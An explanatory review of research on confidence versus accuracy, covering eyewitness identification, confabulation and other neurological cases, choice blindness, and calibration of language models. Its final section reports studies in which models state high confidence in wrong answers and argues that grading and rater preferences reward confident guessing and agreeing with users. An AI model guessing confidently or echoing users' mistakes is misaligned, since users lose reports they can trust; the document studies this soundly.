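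In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality headsets to show 842 children and 213 adults a video of two men stealing a woman's bags. The men's faces were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw one lineup with a thief in it and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point emoji scale. Memory was poor even after the longer view, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66 across the groups.

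When children were very sure, their suspect identifications were about 56% correct, where chance would be 50%. Including fillers, the children made 182 choices with the highest confidence, and only 22 (12%) were the thief. Adults almost never said they were very sure. They made eight such choices across both lineups, and all were wrong, though that is too few to tell us much.

The adults' reluctance to say they were very sure supports Semmler's theory, since they seem to have realised that their memories were weak, while the youngest children apparently did not. When the thief was in the lineup, 30% of children aged 5 to 8 were very sure of their answer, compared with 12% of those aged 9 to 13 and 3% of adults. In an earlier study by Winsor and colleagues, children had a better view of the culprit, and even the youngest group's confident identifications of a suspect were correct 87% of the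 time. Confidence may therefore fail this badly only when people both remember poorly and misjudge how well they remember.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Moore and colleagues read Wixted and Wells as promising at least 95% accuracy, so they count even 91% as a counterexample. Wixted and Mickes describe the 89% accuracy at the longest distance as far above chance. A juror could reasonably agree with both and still find 89% too low to convict someone on that evidence alone.

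### One suspect and no fillers

Police often use a showup instead of a lineup, showing the witness a single person, usually someone detained near the scene. Many researchers have advised police to avoid showups because the suspect is obvious and there are no fillers to reveal a mistake.

In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026), Mickes, Amendola and colleagues tested 229 visitors to a science festival. Each visitor looked at an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away, talked with a researcher for five minutes, and then saw either the same actor or a similar one in different clothes. All 72 people who said it was definitely the same person were right. Of the 36 who said it was the same person but were less sure, 29 (about 81%) were right. Because each visitor was shown only one person, with no lineup fillers, these figures include every mistaken identification.

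A 100% record over 72 identifications is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The visitors also knew they would have to recognise the actor, had a good view and waited only five minutes. Their memories, with a d′ of 2.58, were therefore much stronger than those of the children in the virtual reality study.

The researchers also studied 153 police showups in Denver and Hartford. They couldn't be sure who was guilty, so two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence against each suspect. With 11 ambiguous cases left out, that evidence was strong in 72 of the 79 cases (91%) where the witness said the suspect was definitely the culprit, 35 of the 36 (97%) where the witness said "probably", and only 4 of the 10 where the witness said "possibly". Hesitation was a useful warning, but there was no sign that the most confident witnesses were more accurate than the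 fairly confident ones.

However, the other evidence may not have been fully independent of the witness. Police who hear a confident identification may search harder for evidence against that suspect. A witness may also grow more confident if she sees that an officer has found her stolen phone in the suspect's pocket. In an earlier experiment that Mickes and colleagues discuss, the suspect stood beside a police officer and held his hands as if handcuffed, and half of the people who wrongly identified him were highly confident. In laboratory showups without the officer and the handcuffed pose, 27% of those who made a wrong identification were highly confident.

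## Patients who confabulate and patients who doubt what they see

A confident witness who picks the wrong man usually did see someone commit the crime, but some people with brain damage are just as sure that they lived through events that never happened, or that they still have a job they left years ago. Other people have vivid experiences they know are false, or see accurately but feel that nothing around them is real.

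### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Henry, a patient described in *Stranger than Fiction*, has a poor memory because of damage to his frontal lobes. He says correctly that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he had four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He is sincere both times. His answers fit together only because he changed a fact about his children to suit a mistake about his marriage, which is a problem for Descartes's test of trusting an experience if it fits with the rest of one's life.

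Henry's confabulations are provoked, meaning that he produces them in reply to questions, whereas spontaneous confabulations come without prompting. The distinction goes back to the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901, and *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the present terms to a later revision by Michael Kopelman. Healthy people also produce something like provoked confabulations when a memory test is hard enough, as they did with the word lists that left out an associated word.

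In the most serious form of confabulation, patients act on what they say. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two women whose false ideas came from real habits. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an artery burst in her brain, believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

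Most confabulations are ordinary, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, and an observer who doesn't know the patient's life can't tell them from true memories. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient known as MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although there was no friend.

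### Measuring confabulators' confidence

The lawyer's search for her files is some evidence that she was confident, since people seldom look for papers they don't believe exist. But such behaviour doesn't show whether she was less sure of her false beliefs than of her true ones. To find out, researchers need to collect confidence ratings for both.

Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski and colleagues (2016), in *Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)*, gave general-knowledge questions to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. The patients had to answer every question and rate the probability that each answer was correct. They then chose which answers to volunteer to get the best score. Patients who were currently confabulating were worse than those who had never confabulated at judging whether their answers were right and at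 deciding which ones to volunteer. Patients who had stopped confabulating were still poor judges of their answers, but they were as good as those who had never confabulated at deciding which ones to volunteer.

So people can apparently stop confabulating before their confidence becomes a good guide to accuracy again. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, considers whether such patients still have the false memories but have learned not to trust them. If so, they are doing what Hume recommended to people whose condition makes their ideas too lively. However, Hebscher's study tested general knowledge, and a patient could judge that poorly but judge memories of her own life better.

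*What are confabulators' memories made of?* (Ciaramelli and Ghetti, 2007) compared the experience of remembering with memory for details. Five confabulators, seven other patients and 12 healthy people studied a list of words. In a later test, they said whether they remembered encountering each word they recognised or just knew it had been on the list, and then answered two questions about how it had been presented. Healthy people and other patients who reported remembering also tended to get these details right, but among the confabulators, reports of remembering were unrelated to accuracy on the details.

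A second experiment suggested why. When the confabulators explained what they remembered, they mostly described things from their own lives that were related to the word but not to the list. A man who sees the word "dog", for example, might recall walking his own dog and say that he remembers studying the word. His memory of the walk could be vivid and accurate, but he mistakes it for evidence that he studied the word, much as students in the photograph experiment chose the wrong lake because they remembered a different one.

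Familiarity can mislead similarly. *Disordered recognition memory* (Moulin, 2013) discusses two patients with dementia who seemed to have constant déjà vu and who claimed to recognise a very large number of new items on memory tests. Healthy people have déjà vu too, but according to *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, even persistent déjà vu does not normally make people believe they have lived through the moment before. They notice that the feeling is strong and that it must be wrong.

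Some patients seem more confident about everything they remember. *Increased memory confidence and delusions in Alzheimer's disease* compared Alzheimer's patients with and without delusions. In this small sample, the patients with delusions tended to give more high-confidence answers, both right and wrong, although the difference was statistically significant only for right answers. If the pattern is real, it resembles a lax criterion in signal detection theory. These patients' confidence might still rank right answers above wrong ones, but high confidence from them would be weaker evidence that an answer is right than high confidence from someone more cautious.

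### A missing filter or a false feeling of rightness

Confabulation requires something besides forgetting to go wrong, so the old explanation that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory is incomplete. *Comparing and Contrasting* reports no equivalent of confabulation in patients whose damage is limited to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. These patients may forget almost everything that happens to them and get individual facts wrong, but the stories they tell are consistent.

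Schnider thinks that confabulators who act on their false ideas have lost a filter that normally suppresses memories irrelevant to the present. He tests the filter by showing people a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and asking whether each one has already appeared. He then shows the same pictures again and asks people to identify only repetitions within the new run. In the first run, a familiar picture must be a repetition, but in the second every picture is familiar, so people need to sense whether they have seen it already in that run or only in the first.

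Healthy people do this almost effortlessly, and patients with amnesia who do not confabulate do about as well in the later run as in the first. Confabulating patients say "yes" to more and more pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run, even when the runs are 30 to 60 minutes apart. The more of these mistakes they make, the more confused they are about the date, where they are and why they are there. Individual patients stop confabulating as they recover on the task.

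According to Schnider, the filter lies in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a small area above the eye sockets. Electrical recordings from healthy people suggest that it acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person recognises what the memory is about at 400 to 600 milliseconds. In monkeys, damage to the same area makes it hard to abandon an expectation that has stopped coming true. The psychiatrist had a similar difficulty and kept looking for patients she never found.

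If Schnider is right, a memory that should have been filtered out takes the same form as thoughts about the present. The lawyer should then be as confident that she is due in court as she is of anything true about her day, and she could not find the error by examining the thought. Her confidence about other matters could still be justified. She had been a lawyer and had gone to court, so the only fabricated part was that she had to be there now.

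The psychologists Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch propose that confabulators lack a working "feeling of rightness", a quick, intuitive sense that a memory is the one they were trying to retrieve. In *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009), Gilboa argues that confabulation also requires failures in the slower, conscious checks that might catch a false memory and in control over whether to act on it. On this account, a patient's confidence should be a poor guide to the accuracy of almost anything they retrieve, whether or not it concerns the present.

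The two theories differ in what happens when a signal is missing. If Schnider's filter fails, nothing marks a memory as irrelevant, so the patient accepts it by default. A patient who lacks a feeling of rightness, however, might be expected to hesitate over true and false memories alike. Confabulators are usually sure of themselves, so either the feeling must occur too readily or the mind must accept memories unless something feels wrong. The second possibility would bring the two theories closer together.

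Two findings favour Gilboa and Moscovitch. Some confabulators accept very implausible statements about their own past, which a failure to filter memories for present relevance would not explain. Hebscher's confabulators also misjudged answers to general-knowledge questions, which are not tied to a particular time. But *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a result that is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the theory. Patients with damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, were poor at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall, yet their confidence in the answers they gave was normal. One kind of judgement about memory can therefore be impaired without affecting confidence in general.

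Both groups may be partly right, each about a different but neighbouring area of the brain. In Hebscher's study, poor judgement of answers went with damage just below the front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Patients who were also poor at deciding which answers to give had further damage in the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, where Schnider places his filter. This would fit the idea that the first area helps a person judge a memory and the second helps keep her from acting on it.

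### Anton syndrome and blindsight

People with Anton syndrome have gone blind, usually because strokes have damaged the visual cortex on both sides, but insist they can see. They describe a doctor's clothes wrongly, walk into furniture and may blame the lighting. The syndrome is named after the neurologist Gabriel Anton, who described such patients in 1899. Much earlier, the philosopher Seneca wrote about Harpaste, a woman in his household who did not know she had gone blind and kept asking to move because the house was dark.

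It is unclear what these patients experience. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a patient who had lost all sight but could still form visual images, and suggested that the patient mistook the images for perception. If so, an image might be passing the threshold that people use to tell reality from imagination. Some patients may instead have no visual experience at all and fail to notice that it has gone. In that case, they are certain that they see even though they experience nothing vivid. Patients' reports can't show which explanation is right, because a patient would say "I see a blue tie" in either case.

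Blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing, is nearly the reverse of confabulation. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues tested a man known as GY, who had lost much of his sight on one side after a head injury in childhood. He correctly judged whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field about 70% of the time. After each answer he could bet a small or a large sum on being right, but he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers, so he won much less than he could have.

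Fleming and Lau note that other patients have hunches that track their accuracy, so confidence isn't always useless in blindsight. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. In signal detection terms, they would have some sensitivity and a very strict criterion. If he is right, blindsight would not show accuracy without any experience. It would still show that experience can be much poorer than the information it goes with, so a patient who dismissed everything he could barely see would reject many correct answers.

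### Vivid experiences that people know are unreal

In 1760, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, who was nearly blind from cataracts. Lullin saw men and women, birds, carriages and buildings, and knew that none of them was there. Doctors now call hallucinations that follow a loss of sight Charles Bonnet syndrome.

The hallucinations can be sharper than anything a patient still sees with her eyes. If she judged by vividness, she would believe in the little man in the embroidered coat and doubt her daughter, who looks blurred beside him. She concludes that the man isn't real because he makes no sound, her hand goes through him, nobody else sees him, and people of that size don't exist. Carneades recommended checks of this sort, and they work here even though the hallucination stays just as lifelike.

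Doctors usually reserve the diagnosis for patients who know that what they see is unreal, so these patients do not show that most people with hallucinations can recognise them. A patient who believed the little man was real would probably get a different diagnosis. Some patients with this diagnosis also believe the hallucination at first, especially when it is of something ordinary, such as a cat on the sofa.

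Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming. In the 1970s and 1980s, Keith Hearne and Stephen LaBerge independently confirmed this in sleep laboratories by having dreamers move their eyes in a prearranged pattern. Many lucid dreams begin when the dreamer notices something impossible, and some people train themselves to look for such signs. For instance, they may read a line of text twice, since writing in dreams tends to change.

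Lucid dreamers can dismiss a dream while it lasts, which one of Lucullus' opponents said nobody could do. But this does not give Descartes the sure sign he wanted, because the same person may believe every part of an ordinary dream later that night. She may also dream that she has woken up (a false awakening) and conclude that the dream is over.

Anyone with a virtual reality headset can experience something similar while awake. Singleton and Fotopoulou (2026) report in *Presence Is Reality* that people's heart rate and skin conductance rise when they stand at the edge of a virtual drop, even though they know the floor in front of them is solid. In Jacovides' terms, the scene has phenomenological vivacity but not doxastic vivacity, because they don't believe the drop is real.

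### When real things feel unreal

People with derealisation see their surroundings accurately, but the world seems dreamlike, flat or behind glass. Many healthy people feel this briefly when exhausted or very anxious, but for some people it lasts months or years. They still know that the world is real, and doctors diagnose the disorder only in people who do.

Waxman interprets Hume's vivacity as a felt sense of reality. A woman with derealisation has sensations without that feeling, so by this test she would have to count the street in front of her as an idea rather than an impression. Some patients say things look blurred, but others say they look unusually sharp, so the loss of that feeling is not simply faintness. A scene can therefore be detailed, accurate and present and still feel unreal.

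Singleton and Fotopoulou think that the feeling of reality depends partly on whether the senses agree with one another and with what the brain predicts. They note that virtual environments can produce something like derealisation when the senses conflict, such as when a sound does not match what a person sees. If they are right, the feeling is some evidence that a scene is real, since a real street usually looks, sounds and feels like the same street. But a convincing simulation could also produce that agreement, and a sick or tired brain could fail to produce it in a real street.

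### What injured brains reveal about healthy ones

Someone who defends confidence as a guide could object that these cases involve damage. The psychiatrist's misplaced certainty might reveal nothing about the certainty of people with intact brains, just as bad readings from a cracked thermometer are no reason to distrust a working one.

The objection is right that a group of confabulators can't show how often healthy people are confidently wrong, just as Garrett's wrongful convictions couldn't show how often confident witnesses are. Confabulation is also more than an extreme version of ordinary false memory. After studying a list of words related to "sleep", for example, healthy people often claim to remember "sleep" itself, even though it wasn't on the list. Patients with ventromedial damage make this mistake less often. They seem to be worse at some kinds of checking but less influenced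 by the general knowledge that misleads healthy people.

The objection is weaker for the mechanism. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* reports brain scans of healthy people who had to say whether they had seen or only imagined certain items. Those with less activity in a region linked to confabulation mistook more imagined items for ones they had seen. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the process that fails in confabulators also varies among healthy people and affects the same kind of mistake.

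When intact, that process evidently detects some distortions in memory. In six experiments, Kerrén, Zhao and Griffiths (2024), in *A reduction in self-reported confidence accompanies the recall of memories*, taught people the colours or locations of objects and then asked them to recall these. Their answers sometimes drifted towards more typical colours or locations. Someone who had learned a particular shade of orange might recall a more standard one. People tended to be less confident when this happened, so their confidence partly reflected the distortion even though they gave the distorted answer.

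A healthy person therefore has a warning signal that a confabulator may lack. But she can't tell from how sure she feels whether hers is working, because the psychiatrist felt sure too. Lucullus faced the same problem when he appealed to the soundness of a waking person's mind.

### Invented reasons for real choices

Healthy people confabulate most readily about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a shop stall where passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The share of people who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When asked for their reasons, people mentioned qualities such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, and some looked at the interviewer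 as if he were mad.

If position had made no difference, each pair should have attracted about 25% of the choices, so position must have changed the choice of at least a fifth of the shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way, and mistake that theory for a report of what went on in their minds. Ben Newell and David Shanks have objected that position may have worked indirectly. Shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right, and if the last pair seemed slightly better, "it seemed better made" would be an accurate report of why they chose it. The pair would still not be better made, but the shopper's account of her own mind would be grounded.

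Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In six of the trials, the experimenter then handed over the photograph the person had supposedly chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these, he had used a conjuring trick to swap it for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even counting everyone who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, they detected no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

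The rest explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked the earrings, but the woman he had picked was not wearing any, so his explanation can't be a report of what led him to choose her. The researchers call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". In a later supermarket experiment, they switched the jams and teas that shoppers had just picked, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

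Johansson, Hall and colleagues also compared the explanations people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Independent raters scored each explanation for how certain, specific and emotional it was, and none of the three scores differed significantly between the swapped and unswapped faces. A listener could therefore have identified the invented reasons about as well by guessing as by judging how sure the speaker sounded.

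That result has two limitations. The raters judged certainty from what people said, and someone may feel less sure than she sounds. The comparison also assumes that people's reasons for their actual choices were grounded, which Nisbett and Wilson would question. If people had also invented many of those reasons on the spot, the two sets of explanations would sound alike for that reason, and the comparison would not be a fair test of whether confidence distinguishes grounded explanations from fabricated ones.

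At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would notice if someone switched the photographs in a study like this one, and 84% said they would.

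## How sure a language model is of its false answers

People who explained a choice they had never made sounded about as sure as people who explained a real one. A language model can likewise write a false answer as fluently as a true one, but researchers can gauge its confidence in other ways. The model computes a probability for every word it might write next, and researchers can record those probabilities. They can also ask the model the same question many times or tell it to state how confident it is.

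### Likely words and true words

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a question and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

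P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to give high probabilities to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. Its probabilities therefore estimate how a text will continue. These estimates usually agree with the facts, because most texts that begin "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris". But if writers often repeat a misconception, the false continuation may be more likely than the true one.

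A model can also learn what kind of answer a question needs without learning the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A low probability doesn't always indicate doubt about the facts, either. If each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of about 35% and an answer of 20 tokens about 12%, even if both are true. Researchers often correct for length by averaging over the tokens, which gives 90% in both cases. But the probability is still split between different ways of saying the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

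### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Answer probability is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, usually corrected for length. Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "90%", when someone asks how sure it is.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model can be well calibrated on one measure of confidence and poorly calibrated on another. The measures also differ in who can use them. Companies often keep answer probabilities private, and few people ask the same question ten times, so most users see only the text of one answer and any confidence it expresses.

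### Semantic entropy

To measure agreement, researchers have to decide when two answers are the same. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens, so comparing the strings would wrongly count them as different answers. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which compares meanings instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a test for confabulation.

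In their test, a model answers the same question ten times. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers then calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The main version estimates it from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group, and performs about as well. Suppose that the answers split 5, 3 and 2. By the simpler version:

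SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers score at most about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning, and 0 when they all have the same meaning, even if all ten are wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation more narrowly than most researchers who study patients do. They mean a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to sample it. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes a similar one, G12D. On Bernecker's definition, the right answers might be confabulations too, like that of the patient who happened to give his correct age. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, since it gives the question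 one score whichever answer the model writes.

The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. For each question, they scored one further answer as right or wrong and checked whether wrong answers came with higher entropy. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 when they calculated entropy from the strings of tokens without grouping them by meaning. A method that showed the model its own answers and asked whether the main one was true scored 0.698, and a classifier on the model's hidden states scored 0.687.

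These figures probably understate how well the test finds confabulations. Lucky guesses count as false alarms, and misconceptions repeated from the training text, which the test isn't designed to catch, count as misses. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case it separated answers giving a company's launch date as 1998 from answers giving 1 October 1998, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

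Longer texts must first be split into claims, because a model that writes a biography twice may mention different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 produce new answers, and measured the entropy of those answers. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

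Comparing a model's repeated answers does not catch errors it makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Carneades' repeated checks improved the odds only if they could fail independently, but ten answers from one model all depend on the same training. If the model learned a falsehood in training, it will repeat it when asked again.

The test has done less well in some later comparisons. In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it on two newer models that could read a passage containing the answer, and found AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74. Average answer probability scored lower in three of the four tests, between 0.55 and 0.57. Farquhar and colleagues had withheld such passages to make confabulation more common. With the passages, the newer models were wrong about 9% to 17% of the time, and more of the remaining errors may have been misreadings that a model would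 repeat each time it answered. Generating the extra answers also took about nine times as long as generating one.

### Confident errors about facts a model has learned

Repeated misconceptions are easy to explain, because the model learned the wrong answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors about facts that a model had learned correctly. They started with questions that a model answered correctly again and again, which they took as a sign that it knew the answers. They then put the same questions in two new settings. In one, a child asked for help with a big school project. In the other, students called Alice and Bob were taking a hard test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

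The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in equal-sized samples. In two small Mistral models, 10% to 40% of the hallucinations were still on the certain side of that threshold. Results were similar for small Llama and Gemma models and a somewhat larger Gemma model.

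Random variation doesn't explain these errors well, because some questions tended to produce confident errors in both settings. On trivia questions, a Mistral model's confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 28% when the researchers measured certainty by token probability. Randomly chosen sets of its errors overlapped by about 5%.

The model evidently had the information it needed to answer correctly, but the altered prompt did not elicit it. Similarly, the people who claimed to have seen objects they had only read about stopped making the mistake when the question made them consider both sources.

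The 10% to 40% figure is a share of the errors. If most of a model's answers are right, the share of its confident answers that are wrong can be much lower. Simhi and colleagues found that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty and low semantic entropy even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. They chose prompts that provoked errors, so their results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

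### Whether training rewards confident guessing

Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, offer a general explanation of why models produce falsehoods at all. They begin with the task of sorting possible answers into valid and invalid ones. Any model that writes answers can also sort them, if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. So if no model could sort the answers well, no well-trained model could avoid writing invalid ones. In its simplest form, the result is:

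error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid answers ÷ number of invalid answers) − δ

The sorting error is the share of answers the model misclassifies in an equal mix of valid answers and random invalid ones. The fraction is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it classifies as valid and how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

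Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. It can only guess which dates are valid, so its error rate is near one half when it sorts valid dates from invalid ones and near 1 when it states those birthdays. To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, who reasoned that the number of things seen exactly once indicates how many remain unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

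A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text. A well-calibrated predictor will therefore produce some falsehoods, but a confidence signal should catch them. A model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over the whole year, giving each date about 0.3%. The date it writes may look confident, but the answer probability is tiny, and ten attempts would produce nearly ten different dates. This part of the theory does not explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because the models they tested had learned the answers.

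After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful and accurate, a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess after this stage because guessing raises their scores on the tests developers use to judge them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses would score 70 on average, while the one that says "I don't know" would score 60.

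They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. The honest model would still score 60, but the guesser would score 70 minus nine points for each of its 30 errors, or −200.

Some evidence fits the idea that post-training encourages overconfidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers have less reason to improve calibration if they don't report it.

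The argument about grading explains why a model answers when it could abstain. It explains less well why the model sounds sure, because a grader that looked only at the final answer would still give the point to a model that said it was guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives another reason. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so this training would reward sounding confident even if no test did.

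Other researchers emphasize causes that a change in grading would not remove. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that looks up a fixed list of answers, does simple sums and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never give a false answer. The two claims are compatible, because this system also fails to give the true answer to most questions. The two groups disagree about whether answering "I don't know" in those cases should count as a hallucination, and a user who needs to know when to trust an answer would probably say it shouldn't.

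*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings might repeat a user's mistake even if it lost points for errors on every test. This adds to Kalai and colleagues' explanation and suggests that new grading rules would need to apply to the ratings as well as the tests.

### How well recent models state their confidence

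Most studies of the best-known commercial models use stated confidence because researchers can collect it without access to the model's workings. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, following a preregistered plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. One explanation is that accuracy falls quickly as questions get harder, while confidence changes much less.

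Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. They asked the models to predict the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. They took the true chances from life tables. For predictions within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was about 10%. Across all four ranges, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stated 54% on average, almost exactly the true chance. The other models stated 67% on average when the true chance was 53%.

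In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. Some questions required mental arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time would give an expected score of 0.1875.

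Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367, behind Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, but their evidence is mainly Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and within each generation the larger model did better. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 at its standard setting, but scored 0.121 at its highest.

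A human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and knowing when one is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored about 0.208 by doing the same with that figure. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and the model's by 0.04. One person is too few to show that people in general are better at this, and internet access may have made it easier to tell which answers were right.

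In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on a task closer to office work. The models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition they could search only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search a whole folder. The table shows results for two of the models, limited to answers to which they assigned at least 90% confidence.

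| Model | Documents available | Answers at 90–100% | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant ones only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant ones only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in the top range for every answer, so a user could hardly tell from its confidence which answers to check. Fable 5 was better calibrated and varied its confidence more. When it stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, it was right about 65% of the time, so its lower numbers were a useful warning even though they were too high.

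Sánchez also gave the models an easier quiz about charts, on which GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same on both tests, but its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the harder one, so it was well calibrated on the chart quiz and overconfident on the other.

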